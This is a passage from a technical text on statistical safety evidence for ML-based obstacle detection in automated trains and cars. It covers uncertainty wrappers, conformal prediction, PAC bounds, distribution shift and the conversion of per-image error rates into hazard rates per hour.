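The acceptable limit can also vary with the situation. In their simulation of one vehicle following another, Groß and colleagues accepted a probability of 10⁻⁵ that the estimate of the road's grip was wrong in the dangerous direction when a driver was supervising, and 10⁻⁶ otherwise. With a fast controller, the average safe gap was 14.7 m under the worst-case assumption about grip. It fell to 13.7 m with one fixed uncertainty estimate, 12.6 m with an estimate for each situation, and 12.3 m when the limit also varied. The simulation assumes the error distribution is known. Supporting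 the 10⁻⁵ limit by counting errors would require about 300,000 error-free cases in every leaf.

They also point out that ISO 26262 limits how finely engineers may divide operating situations, for a reason unrelated to sample size. A hazard divided among many narrow situations can look rare in each, so the safety function would get a lower integrity level than the hazard as a whole warrants.

### Tests of the wrapper

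A decision tree's error bounds can jump abruptly at a split. If the tree splits at a distance of 15 m, pedestrians at 14.9 m and 15.1 m can get very different bounds, although the images are nearly identical. Each bound is still valid as an average over its leaf, but a vehicle about 15 m from a pedestrian might switch back and forth between driving and braking. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) tested five ways of smoothing the jumps, including random forests, which average many trees, and "soft" trees, which send each case down several branches with different weights.

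The test used a driving simulator with pedestrians up to 25 m away and weather drawn from ten years of German records. The researchers fitted the trees to 1.2 million cases, counted errors on about 400,000 and evaluated the result on another 400,000. No simulated drive supplied images to both the counting and the evaluation data. They used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for none), so lower is better. The plain tree scored 0.122, random forests 0.119 and soft trees 0.162.

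Gerber and colleagues also report the part of the Brier score that comes from underestimating the error rate. It was below 0.000001 for the plain tree and 0.059 for random forests, and they conclude that the smoother methods are overconfident. This comparison is probably unfair. The calculation compares each estimate with the error rate among cases that have the same estimate. A smooth method gives nearly every case its own value, so the observed rate in each group is often 0% or 100%, and the gap looks large even if the estimates are good. The soft tree's figures fit this explanation, since miscalibration appears to account for 0.16238 of its total Brier score of 0.16239. The test does show that smooth estimates, like continuous scores, can't be checked value by value. The pedestrian detector was far from any safety target. The variance in its results implies that it failed in at least 28%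 of cases.

A car approaching a sign takes many pictures of it, and combining them should reduce errors. But the errors are correlated, as they are in video frames, because rain or dirt that spoils one picture usually spoils the next. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, measured the effect on 1,307 series of German traffic sign photographs with artificial rain, darkness, haze and six other defects added.

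The network misread 7.9% of single images. A majority vote over all the pictures of a sign so far reduced this to 5.6% on average, and to 3.7% once ten pictures were available. The researchers then compared several ways of estimating the error of the vote:

- Multiplying the individual uncertainties, as if errors were independent, gave estimates that were too low in almost every tenth of the cases.
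- Taking the lowest individual uncertainty did much better, but it tends to select estimates that are too low by chance.
- Taking the highest was safe but too cautious to be of much use.
- A new tree with extra conditions, such as the share of earlier pictures that agreed with the vote, had the best Brier score and showed no underestimation on the test data.

The new tree had at least 200 cases in every leaf and a confidence level of 99.9%. Its lowest bound was 0.72%, which applied to 65.9% of the cases. The lowest bound from a wrapper that used one image at a time was more than twice as high and applied to about half as many cases. More images of the same kind would not lower the 0.72% much. If the leaf with that bound held a similar share of the roughly 110,000 images used for counting, it contained over 70,000, so the bound would be close to the network's actual error rate there.

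The 0.72% bound may be too low. The 110,000 images come from 392 series, each copied 28 times with different artificial defects, but the binomial formula treats every image as independent. If the network's errors on one sign always occurred together, even 392 signs without an error would support an upper bound of only 1.7% at this confidence level. The true figure lies between these extremes, and the study gives no way to tell where.

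In medicine, dependence between cases affected the results. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, applied the method to flow cytometry, in which a machine measures the cells of a blood sample one by one and a specialist or a model sorts them into types. The samples came from 100 healthy donors, with about 65,000 measured events each. They used 33 donors to build the trees, 33 to count errors and 34 for testing, and set the confidence level of the error bounds at 99%. Small neural networks identified four types of immune cell and were already right on more than 99% of events.

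The researchers added up the leaf bounds to get a range for the number of cells of each type in a sample. The lower end allowed for events the model might have wrongly assigned to that type, and the upper end for events it might have wrongly left out. The ranges were usually wider where the model's count was visibly off. They mostly contained the specialist's count but were too narrow for some samples. Jöckel and colleagues suspect this is because events from one blood sample depend on each other, and add that collecting enough independent events would take an unrealistic number of samples. The data include 2.3 million events but come from only 33 people. In the extreme case where all errors in a sample occur together, 33 error-free samples would support a limit of 13%.

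Independent data would not have solved the whole problem. A leaf bound is an average over donors, so the error rate for one unusual donor can exceed a correct bound. In one of the samples where the range was too narrow, the model had misclassified a cluster of cells and the wrapper marked only part of it as uncertain. In another sample, the wrapper marked many events as uncertain because the model disagreed with the specialist's labels, but inspection showed that the model was right and the labels were wrong.

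### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the network's score being reliable, but it covers a set of answers instead of a single one. *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?* describes the usual recipe for a classifier, given a target miss rate α and n labelled images, as follows.

1. For each labelled image, take the softmax value of the true answer and subtract it from 1. A large result means that the network found the truth unlikely.
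2. Sort the n results and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
3. For a new image, output every answer whose result would be at or below the cut-off.

The set contains the true answer with probability between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), provided the new image comes from the same source as the labelled ones. A badly calibrated network produces larger sets, but the guarantee still holds.

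For the train, an easy image might give the set {clear} and a hard one the set {clear, obstacle}. A natural rule would be to proceed only when the set contains "clear" alone. Setting α at 5% doesn't guarantee that at most 5% of single answers are wrong, because sets with two answers raise the average coverage without making any single answer more likely to be correct. Suppose 500 of 10,000 sets omit the true answer. A set with both answers always includes it, so all 500 errors are among the single answers. The error rate among single answers is then 6.25% if 8,000 images get one, and 50% if only 1,000 do.

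Conformal prediction bounds the remaining error rate, since the share of all images that get a single wrong answer can't exceed α. The selective error, which is the error rate among images that get a single answer, can be as high as α/q, where q is the share of images with a single answer. To keep it at or below 0.1% when q = 0.8, the engineers would have to set α to 0.08%.

The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of labelled images that the engineers might have collected, but they will collect only one. With α = 0.08%, the recipe needs at least 1,249 images, and with exactly that many, the cut-off is the largest result. Averaged over many such samples, the miss rate is 0.08%, but about 37% of samples lead to a higher rate, and 5% of them to more than 0.24%. To be 95% sure that their cut-off misses at most 0.08%, the engineers need 3,744 images. An error-free direct count at a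 coverage of 0.8 would require the same number of labelled images, so conformal prediction saves no labels here.

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) studies this second average for surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slow simulations in fields such as aircraft design. Engineers want an error range for each region of an aircraft, but some regions have very little data. The rate achieved with one small sample varies widely around its average and often falls below the target. The paper proposes a guarantee that applies to the single predictor engineers will use and that approaches the standard guarantee as the sample grows. Anyone who applies conformal prediction separately to night, rain and snow needs this kind of guarantee, because each condition has only a fraction of the data.

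*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods directly and found that the wrapper gave the most reliable estimates for single answers, a task conformal prediction was not designed for. For sets of answers, combining the two was best at adjusting the set's size to the difficulty of the case and at keeping the promised rate within particular conditions. A train has to proceed or brake, so it needs an error bound for a single answer, and of the two methods only the wrapper provides one directly.

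### A bound on the probability of an unsafe run

Wrappers and conformal prediction bound the errors of a classifier. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* goes further and bounds the probability that a robot's whole run ends in an unsafe state, which makes it the closest formal counterpart to the argument from a confidence threshold. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct" and means that a bound holds with high probability over the sample.)

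The method extends histogram binning by computing an exact binomial confidence interval for the accuracy in each bin, splitting the error risk δ equally among the bins. The bins work like the leaves of a wrapper, but divide cases by score instead of by weather.

An experiment on ImageNet photographs shows why the range matters. A fast network handled the easy images and passed the rest to a slow one. The researchers allowed a combined error of up to 24.3%, two percentage points above the slow network's error. When they chose the threshold from the observed accuracies alone, the error was 24.5%, just over the limit. When they used the ends of the ranges, it was 23.3%.

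For the robot, the classifier looks at a camera image and outputs a score for the danger that the robot is past its last chance to stop. A state is "recoverable" if the robot can take its next planned action and still brake safely afterwards. When the score reaches a threshold γ, a backup policy brakes the robot and the run ends. Let p be the probability that a run without this monitor ever reaches an unrecoverable state, and m the probability that the classifier fails to flag the first such state. Then

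P(unsafe run) ≤ p × m

The robot behaves as it would without the monitor until it reaches the first unrecoverable state or the monitor stops it, and stopping early does no harm. At the first unrecoverable state, the classifier either flags the danger and the robot brakes in time, or misses it and the run counts as unsafe in the bound. The engineers estimate p by letting the robot run without the monitor, and m by running the classifier on the first unrecoverable state of each failed run. They compute an upper bound for each estimate with an error risk of δ/2. They then choose the highest threshold γ at which the product of the two bounds stays below the target, so that the robot stops no more often than necessary. They don't need to correct for trying many thresholds, because the number of test states stays the same and a higher γ can only add misses.

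The score doesn't have to be calibrated, and the frames of a video don't have to be independent, because each run contributes at most one state to the count. The theorem has other conditions:

- Every run starts in a recoverable state.
- The same action in the same state always has the same result, so braking distance can't vary by chance.
- The backup policy always brings the robot to a safe stop from a recoverable state, and the robot never resumes the run afterwards.
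- The test runs are independent and have the same distribution of starting states as the runs in operation.
- The simulator matches reality. The paper explicitly leaves aside the gap between the two.
- The engineers can identify the first unrecoverable state in each failed run. The paper's main text describes collecting the first unsafe state, such as the moment of collision, but its proof requires the earlier moment when braking could still help.

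This list no longer includes the calibration premise. It still includes the premises about the fallback and about unchanged conditions, which are now stricter. Deterministic braking is a questionable assumption for a freight train, because its stopping distance depends on its load and on whether there are wet leaves on the rails.

The researchers tested the method in a simulator of furnished rooms, with a navigation policy that avoided collisions in only about 30% of its runs. They used 20,000 runs for calibration and aimed for an unsafe rate of at most 10%, with 99% confidence. Since p was about 0.7, the classifier could miss at most one in seven dangerous states. The monitored robot met the target but reached its goal less often. A fixed threshold of 0.5 did not meet the target. Using the observed frequencies without bounds worked about as well in this test but carried no guarantee.

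A railway needs a target far below 10%, and the product form makes one easier to reach. Suppose one run in 1,000 would reach an unrecoverable state without the monitor, and the classifier misses at most one such state in 1,000. The probability of an unsafe run is then about one in a million, though neither factor is that small. To show that the classifier's miss rate is this low, with half of a 5% error risk assigned to that claim, the engineers need about 3,700 first unrecoverable states, all of them flagged. At one per 1,000 runs, that means 3.7 million runs without the monitor, which only a simulator can provide. Staging dangerous situations on a test track would not replace these runs, because the theorem requires a sample of the situations that the train would actually get into, in the same proportions.

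## What must stay the same between testing and operation

The fourth premise is that operation resembles the test. The operational distribution is the mix of images and true answers that the train meets in use, and distribution shift is any difference between that mix and the one in the test data. Some shift is certain on a real line, because seasons change, vegetation grows and the operator alters the timetable. The harm it does depends on which part of the mix has changed.

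### Three kinds of shift

Let X be the image and Y the true answer, "clear" or "obstacle".

In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(X), differs between testing and use, but the relation between image and answer, P(Y | X), stays the same (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026, *Expectation Consistency Loss*). For example, suppose an operator tests a line mostly by day and then opens it to night trains. Dark images become more common, but any particular dark image is as likely to show an obstacle as before.

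Label shift is a change in how often each true answer occurs, while the images that go with each answer look the same as before. For example, fallen trees after a storm might raise the share of images with an obstacle from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000.

Conditional shift is a change in what the same image is likely to show. Suppose a dark shape at a certain bend has always been a bush. After the railway removes the bush, an image with the same dark shape usually shows a person or an animal.

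| What changes | Ordinary calibration | Counted selective error | What can repair the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common each input is | Can fail; only calibration for each individual input always survives | Can fail | Reweighting the test data, if the engineers know how the mix has changed |
| How common each true answer is | Fails | Fails, but the error rate for each true answer survives | The new frequencies of the true answers |
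| The relation between input and answer | Fails | Fails | Fresh labels |

Label shift breaks even a score that is right about every individual image. For a "clear" prediction, the odds of an error grow in proportion to the odds of an obstacle:

new odds of an error = old odds of an error × (new odds of an obstacle / old odds of an obstacle)

At a score of 0.999, the old odds of an error are 1 to 999. If obstacles become ten times as common, the new odds are about 10 to 999, so the train is wrong about 1% of the time at that score instead of 0.1%. Engineers who know the new frequency can use the same formula to correct the score.

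Under label shift, obstacles become more or less frequent but look the same, so the share of obstacle images that the train accepts as "clear" does not change. If that share is 2% and one image in 10,000 shows an obstacle, the train misses an obstacle in two images per million. If one image in 1,000 shows an obstacle, the figure rises to 20 per million. Engineers who state the share and the frequency of obstacles separately can update the safety case by changing only the frequency.

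Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows that two careful testers can measure different accuracies for the same classifier if they test it on different mixes of inputs. In the example, the classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester photographs 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%, while another photographs 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and at that ratio the accuracy is 90.7%.

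### Why a change of inputs can break calibration

Suppose the predictions that the train accepts are wrong 0.2% of the time by day and 5% of the time at night. In the test data, 95% of the accepted images come from the day, so the selective error is

0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.44%

The operator then adds night trains until the accepted images divide evenly:

0.5 × 0.2% + 0.5 × 5% = 2.6%

The selective error is now about six times as high, although the network, the threshold and the error rates by day and by night are unchanged. Calibration fails in the same way. If every accepted image has a score of 0.9956, the score matches the accuracy on the test mix, but the accuracy on the even mix is 0.974.

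This can happen to any score that is not calibrated for each individual input. Let c(x) be the probability that the prediction for image x is correct. It depends only on the relation between image and answer, so covariate shift leaves it alone. The accuracy at a score s is the average of c over the images with that score:

P(correct | S = s) = E[c(X) | S = s]

Ordinary calibration requires this average to equal s. It allows some images to be worse than their score as long as others are better.

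Suppose first that c(x) equals the score for every image. Then the average of c(x) over images with score s is s in any mix of images, so calibration holds under every covariate shift. The prediction for each accepted image is wrong with probability at most 1 − t, so the bound on the selective error also holds.

If the score is calibrated on the test mix but not for each image, some images must have c(x) below their score, to balance those above. A new mix could contain only these images, in their old proportions. This would be a pure covariate shift, because the relation between image and answer would not change, yet the accuracy would be below the score at every score that occurs. Calibration is therefore safe against every change of inputs only if it holds for each input. The bound 1 − t fails in the same way if some accepted images have c(x) below t, since the new mix could contain only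 those.

Barber's proof implies that a finite test can't establish calibration for each input, so engineers have to argue that the particular shift on their line is harmless, as many shifts are. Dong and colleagues prove that the accuracy at a given score stays the same if and only if the average true probability over the images with that score stays the same. In their example, the input is a number that centres on −0.5 in testing and on 0.5 in use. The score and the true probability depend only on the number's absolute value, so the shift doesn't affect calibration. A shift towards more left-hand bends would also be harmless if left-hand and right-hand bends were equally hard at each score. Dong and colleagues check their condition without labels from operation by estimating the true probabilities with an additional output of the network, so the check is only as good as that output.

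Calibration within groups partly protects against a change in the mix of inputs. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) proves that such calibration carries over to a new mix if functions built from the groups can closely approximate the ratio of each input's new frequency to its old one. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) describes similar earlier results for a sufficiently rich family of groups. For example, a score that is calibrated by day and at night stays calibrated for any ratio of day to night. But if the new night trains run through a foggy valley, the mix has changed within the night group, and average calibration at night gives no protection.

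One hard group can account for nearly all the failures. When Zhou and Wang tested a machine-fault detector on unfamiliar machine types, the hardest type, the valve, mattered as much as the hardest image generators had in their other test. At an error limit of 40%, the exact binomial rule failed in 63% of the runs that included valves and in none of the runs without them.

### Bounds for a limited shift

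An engineer who can't rule out shift may still be able to limit its size. Suppose that covariate shift makes no input more than B times as common as it was in the test. Each kind of accepted error then also becomes at most B times as common, so the new remaining error rate is at most B times the old one, r. Dividing by the new coverage q′ gives the selective error:

P(wrong | S ≥ t, in use) ≤ B × r / q′

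The engineers can measure q′ without labels by counting the images that reach the threshold on the new line. In the day and night example, suppose coverage is 0.8 under all conditions. Night images go from 5% to 50% of the total, so B is 10. The old remaining error rate is 0.8 × 0.44% = 0.352%, and the bound is 10 × 0.352% / 0.8 = 4.4%. The true figure is lower, at 2.6%, because the bound doesn't account for day images becoming less common.

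To allow for B = 10 and still support a limit of 0.1% in use at unchanged coverage, the engineers have to show a selective error of 0.01% in the test. This takes 29,956 error-free accepted images instead of 2,995. If they know that only the ratio of day to night will change, they can use fewer images by testing the two conditions separately. About 3,700 error-free accepted images from each are enough to show, at an overall confidence level of 95%, that both error rates are below 0.1%, so the limit holds for every ratio of day to night.

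B is infinite if the train meets something that was absent from the test. The total variation distance, d, can handle this case. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the test mix and the operational distribution assign to the same event. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) gives the standard result that the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 changes by at most d. Being both accepted and wrong is such a quantity, 1 if it happens and 0 if not, so

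new remaining error rate ≤ r + d

If d covers images and true answers together, this bound holds for all three kinds of shift, but it is far too loose for safety targets. Suppose the test images contained no snow, but 1% of the images in operation do, and the rest keep their old proportions. Then d is 0.01, so even if the test found no errors, the bound is about a hundred times higher than a target of 0.0001 for the remaining error rate. The bound covers the unlikely case in which the train accepts and misreads every snow image. But even if the train accepted only half of the snow images and misread 2% of those, the errors would add 0.0001 to the error rate, which is the whole target.

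The engineers also cannot obtain d by comparing two sets of photographs. No two photographs are identical, so the total variation distance between the sets is 1 even if they come from the same line on the same day. A useful value of B or d has to come from knowledge of the operation, such as the timetable and weather records, and it covers only the conditions that somebody thought to list. All these assumptions fail if an adversary chooses the inputs, because an adversary who finds one image that the network accepts and misreads can place it in front of the train repeatedly.

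### Reweighting the test data

If the engineers know how much each input's frequency has changed, they can correct the count by weighting each case by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) proves that the calibration loss on the old data, weighted this way, equals the loss on the new distribution. The same identity holds for error rates.

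Suppose 10,000 test images are accepted, 9,500 taken by day with 19 errors and 500 taken at night with 25. To represent an even mix of day and night images, each day image gets a weight of 0.5/0.95 = 0.526 and each night image a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10. The weighted error count is 19 × 0.526 + 25 × 10 = 260, which gives the correct error rate of 260 / 10,000 = 2.6%.

Most of that figure now depends on 500 images. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 1,900, so the 10,000 images are about as informative as 1,900 images from the new mix. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that large ratios may require larger calibration samples, and that capping the weights makes the estimate less variable but generally biased. *Conformal Selective Prediction with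 General Risk Control* (2026) uses such weights to control the error among accepted cases under covariate shift.

For a railway, the weights could come from a model of the line. Wiesbrock proposes an ontology, a structured description of everything that can occur in the operating domain, with a probability attached to each possibility. Engineers state how common each condition is by itself and how conditions depend on each other, for instance that it is warmer in summer than in winter. Algorithms then compute the probability of every combination. Wiesbrock demonstrates this for automatic train operation, using the model to draw representative test cases and to re-evaluate results from earlier tests. Any mistake in the stated frequencies also affects the weighted result.

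### When the weights are unknown

Often the engineers have labelled images from the test line but only unlabelled ones from the new line, and they have to estimate the weights by comparing the two sets. *Distribution-free binary classification* calls the problem "hopeless" if the weights are both unknown and arbitrarily ill-behaved. Knowing a limit B is not enough to solve it, and an artificial case shows why.

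Suppose half of the accepted test predictions are wrong, with no visible pattern, and no input ever repeats. On the new line, the inputs the network misreads could become twice as common while the others disappear, or the reverse could happen. The selective error would be 100% in the first case and zero in the second, and both satisfy B = 2. In both cases, the engineers would see test errors scattered at random and new images unlike any they have labelled. A method that approved the system in the good case would therefore also approve it in the bad one, so a valid method must reject it in both.

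*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for an operator who wants a system to answer at least a given share of inputs, with at most a given share of the answers wrong. Suppose a method is given only B and the data, and is valid in every case that B allows. Then for any amount of data, there is a case where the operator's requirement can be met with room to spare, but the method still refuses at least half the time. The proof uses a limit of 50% on both shares, but the reasoning in the artificial case works for rare errors too. The result is consistent with the bound B × r / q′, which is always valid under covariate shift, but it means that engineers who know only B can't count on more data to improve on that worst case.

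To avoid the impossibility, Liu and colleagues divide the inputs into cells in advance and assume the weight is constant within each cell. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Estimate the weight of each cell from its share of the new inputs and its share of the test inputs, capped at B.
2. For each threshold on a list fixed beforehand, compute an upper bound on the weighted error, using labelled cases that played no part in estimating the weights.
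3. Require this bound to clear the limit by a margin that covers the error in the estimated weights.
4. Check on further unlabelled inputs from the new distribution that the coverage is high enough.
5. Return the passing threshold with the highest guaranteed coverage, or refuse if none passes.

In simulations of 1,024 settings, the procedure, which uses estimated weights, certified a threshold in 8, while a similar method with exact weights did so in 583. Neither issued a false certificate. A plug-in rule, which treats its estimates as exact, certified thresholds in all 1,024 settings but was wrong significantly too often in 662. In one setting, the procedure needed 64 times as much data as the exact-weight method to certify reliably, although the two methods also differ in other details. With about a million cases, the procedure always succeeded with 4 cells, succeeded 72% of the time with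 8, and never succeeded with 16, the number needed to distinguish day from night, dry from wet and four seasons on a railway.

The cells also have to be chosen correctly. Liu and colleagues constructed shifts that satisfied B but made the error-prone inputs within a cell more common. The procedure couldn't detect this and issued false certificates.

Another test used real data. Two language models answered questions about texts, with labelled questions from SQuAD, a standard collection, and unlabelled ones from NewsQA, which uses news articles. The requirement was to answer at least 60% of the questions with at most 10% of the answers wrong. The procedure did not approve either model in any of the 2,000 runs. The NewsQA labels later confirmed that this was correct. At an error rate of 10%, the weaker model could answer only about 5% of the questions and the stronger one about 21%, so more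 data would not have helped. The plug-in rule approved the weaker model in 99.9% of its runs, with 27.8% of the answers wrong.

### Calibration measured under shift

In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling works well on data like the test data but often fails under even a moderate shift in the data. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) made similar measurements with current networks in *Beyond Accuracy*, which also recounts the 2019 result. They took 16 image encoders, most pretrained on satellite images or everyday photographs, and fitted a simple classifier to each on four collections of satellite and aerial images. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

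| Test images | Mean accuracy | ECE of the 16 encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 84% | Below 0.04 on average |
| Motion blur, level 3 | 66% | Below 0.2 for 13 of them |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | Above 0.2 for 15 of them |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | Between 0.32 and 0.82 |
| Sensor noise, level 3 | 15% | Above 0.6 for 7 of them |

With an ECE of 0.2 and a coverage of 0.8, the selective error can reach 25%. Nearly all the calibration errors were in the dangerous direction, with scores higher than the accuracy. Choosing the encoder that was best calibrated on unaltered images would not have helped, because the calibration ranking on those images was almost unrelated to the ranking under level 3 cloud.

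Neither temperature scaling, fitted on 400 unaltered images per collection, nor ensembles of five classifiers repaired the scores. A Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on unaltered images. Lehmann and colleagues also measured the accuracy after rejecting the 10% of images with the lowest scores. At an accuracy of 15%, this can't help much, because 83% of the accepted predictions would be wrong even if every rejected one were wrong too. A threshold of 0.999 would reject far more images, so this test doesn't show how such a threshold would perform in cloud.

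Thick artificial cloud is an extreme case, since it can hide whatever the classifier is meant to recognise. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied changes that occur in practice, such as a new hospital scanner, a different way of staining tissue or wildlife cameras in new places. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Methods designed for calibration under shift were not necessarily better than simpler ones. Ensembles and starting from a large pretrained model both helped. For single models, the most effective step was to add a few unrelated images to the calibration data. But improvements under shift often made calibration worse under the original conditions, so a railway might have to accept a less accurate score on ordinary days to get a better one in fog.

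*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tests a feature-distance signal, which measures how far an image's features inside the network lie from those typical of its predicted class. Such distances are a popular way to recognise unfamiliar inputs, but despite its name, the study includes no shifted images, as Gogulapati points out. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, with 1,000 labelled images and an error limit of 5%, a threshold on the entropy of the softmax output accepted 84.8% of the test images, of which 2.05% were wrong. Combining the distance with two softmax-based scores reduced the share accepted to 80.6%. The 5,000 images the combined score trusted most included 34 errors, compared with 8 for entropy alone. With only 250 labelled images, the combined score could not support the 5% limit. Adding the distance therefore made results worse on ordinary images, and the experiment does not show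 whether it would help in snow. In a safety case, these certificates apply only to clean images from the same source.

### Repairing a threshold and monitoring for shift

Priye and colleagues compared ways of repairing a threshold after a shift. Their classifier sorts requests to a digital assistant by purpose, and some requests fit none of its categories and count as out of scope. The limit on selective error was 10%.

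| Shift | Repair | Selective error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope requests rise to 30% | None | 24.7% | not reported |
| Same | Reweighting with the exact frequencies | 6.5% | 45.5% |
| Same | Reweighting with estimated frequencies | 13.3% | 68.7% |
| 5% conditional shift | Fresh labels | 8.7% | 51.7% |
| 10% conditional shift | Fresh labels | No threshold certified | 0% |

The rise in out-of-scope requests is a label shift. Reweighting brought the error back under the limit only when the new frequencies were exact, and the system then answered far fewer requests. With estimated frequencies, it answered more requests, but the error still exceeded the limit.

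For the conditional shift, Priye and colleagues turned a fraction of the correct, high-scoring predictions into errors and left the requests unchanged. Reweighting by inputs cannot correct for this shift, because every ratio of new to old input frequency is 1. Fresh labels restored the limit when the fraction was 5%. They failed to do so at 10%, because about one in ten high-scoring predictions was then wrong and a stricter threshold could not separate these errors from the correct predictions.

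Engineers have to notice a shift before they can repair the threshold. Changes in the inputs are the easiest to detect, because the train can record the share of night images, the weather and the distribution of scores without labels. Engineers can also turn an assumed limit into an operating rule. If the bound relies on at most half of the images being taken at night, the operator can suspend the service when the share exceeds half. But engineers cannot use these records to detect a conditional shift that leaves the images unchanged.

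Detecting a conditional shift requires labels, which accumulate slowly. Priye and colleagues simulated a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and checked two signals at 40 points in time. When 2.5% of the correct high-scoring predictions had become errors, the monitor detected the shift within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of cases.

A railway would be looking for much smaller changes. Suppose the selective error rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, and staff check a random 5% of the accepted images. They need to check 2,995 images to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. By then the train has acted on about 60,000 images and misread about 60 of them. If staff raise the alarm at the first error they find, they also have about a one in four chance of raising a false alarm within 2,995 checks when the rate is still 0.01%.

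## From errors per decision to hazards per hour

The sixth premise connects an error rate per image to a tolerable hazard rate per hour. To use it, the engineers have to know how often the train encounters a situation in which an error matters, and how often an error in that situation causes harm.

### Four factors

The conversion is a product:

hazards per hour = λ × P(acts) × P(wrong | acts) × P(hazard | wrong)

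Here λ is the hourly number of safety-relevant situations, such as obstacles on the track ahead. The three probabilities refer only to those situations.

| Factor | Example value | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles per hour | 2 a day, or 0.083 | Incident reports and video from the line |
| Chance that the score reaches the threshold when there is an obstacle | 0.6 | A representative sample of obstacle images |
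| Chance that the accepted prediction is then "clear" | 0.02 | The same images, counting those accepted as "clear" |
| Chance that the train can then no longer stop in time | 0.5 | Braking distances, simulation, track tests |

These values give 0.0005 hazards per hour, or one in 2,000 hours, which is 5,000 times the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. To meet that rate with two obstacles a day, the product of the three probabilities would have to be at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. If each factor in the hazard rate is an upper bound at 95% confidence, their product is guaranteed to be an upper bound at only 80% confidence. Guaranteeing 95% for the product requires 98.75% for each factor.

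The first factor can depend on the system as well as on the line. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen et al., 2023) makes this objection to an earlier risk model, which took the frequency of driving scenarios from recordings of experienced human drivers. An automated car that keeps a longer distance or brakes more often meets a different mix of situations than those drivers did. A freight train on a fixed route has less influence on what is in front of it.

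The last factor depends on everything downstream of the network. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) isolates this factor in simulation by fixing the perception failure rate at one in 10,000 hazardous states and varying how often the driving policy fails after a late detection. The paper describes this perception failure rate as quite small compared with the measured reliability of real perception systems.

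### The error rate when there is an obstacle

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) sets a limit on the probability of hazardous behaviour given the hazardous scenario, which is the quantity used in the formula, and accounts separately for how often the scenario occurs. An error rate averaged over all images can't replace this conditional probability, since a detector that labels every image "clear" has a very low average error when obstacles are rare.

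An average does give some information about misses. Let r be the remaining error rate over all images and π the share of images that show an obstacle. In the worst case every error is a missed obstacle, so

P(accepted as "clear" | obstacle) ≤ r / π

If one frame in 10,000 shows an obstacle and r is also 0.0001, the bound is 1, so the train could be missing every obstacle. To lower the bound to 1%, the engineers would have to show that r is at most one in a million, which takes about three million error-free images, only about 300 of which would show an obstacle. A test on 299 obstacle images, none of them accepted as "clear", supports the same 1% limit directly. The images have to be a fair sample of the obstacles the train would meet, so photographs of a dummy on the track in good light would not be enough.

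*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) converts perception error rates into collision rates for automated cars. It multiplies the rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a situation where such an error causes a collision, then adds the results for misses and false alarms. This treats errors and dangerous situations as independent. They may not be, since heavy spray can both hide the vehicle ahead and make it brake. If a car spends 20% of its time in dangerous situations and misses are ten times as common there, the collision rate from misses is about 3.6 times what the average miss rate implies.

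### Ten decisions a second

A camera that delivers ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. An error rate of 0.001 per image therefore gives 36 errors an hour. If the errors are isolated misses, the next frame corrects each one after a tenth of a second, while a train at 120 km/h travels about 3 m. If they are consecutive, the system misses the obstacle for 3.6 seconds, while the train travels 120 m.

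*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses simulations of a car following another vehicle to show the difference. The share of runs without a collision rose with the share of frames in which the car detected the vehicle ahead, but only until detection reached about 75% of frames. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect, and a car with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if its gaps were short enough.

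Suppose an obstacle comes into view 1,200 m ahead of the train, which needs 1,000 m to stop. At 120 km/h, the network has six seconds, or 60 frames, to detect the obstacle, so the dangerous event is a run of 60 misses. If the network misses 10% of obstacle frames and the misses are independent, such a run has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. If it instead misses 10% of obstacles in every frame and detects the rest in every frame, the error rate per frame is the same, but the probability of the run is 10%.

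*The missing link* therefore adds a "linking expression" to the safety case. This formula uses the probabilities of errors in single frames to put an upper bound on the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors. In one example, repeated errors in locating an oncoming vehicle lead to a wrong estimate of its speed, and the car turns left in front of it. The expression may change with conditions, but it always needs an assumption about how errors in successive frames depend on each other. Without one, the only safe upper bound on the probability of 60 misses in a row is the probability of a single miss, here 10%.

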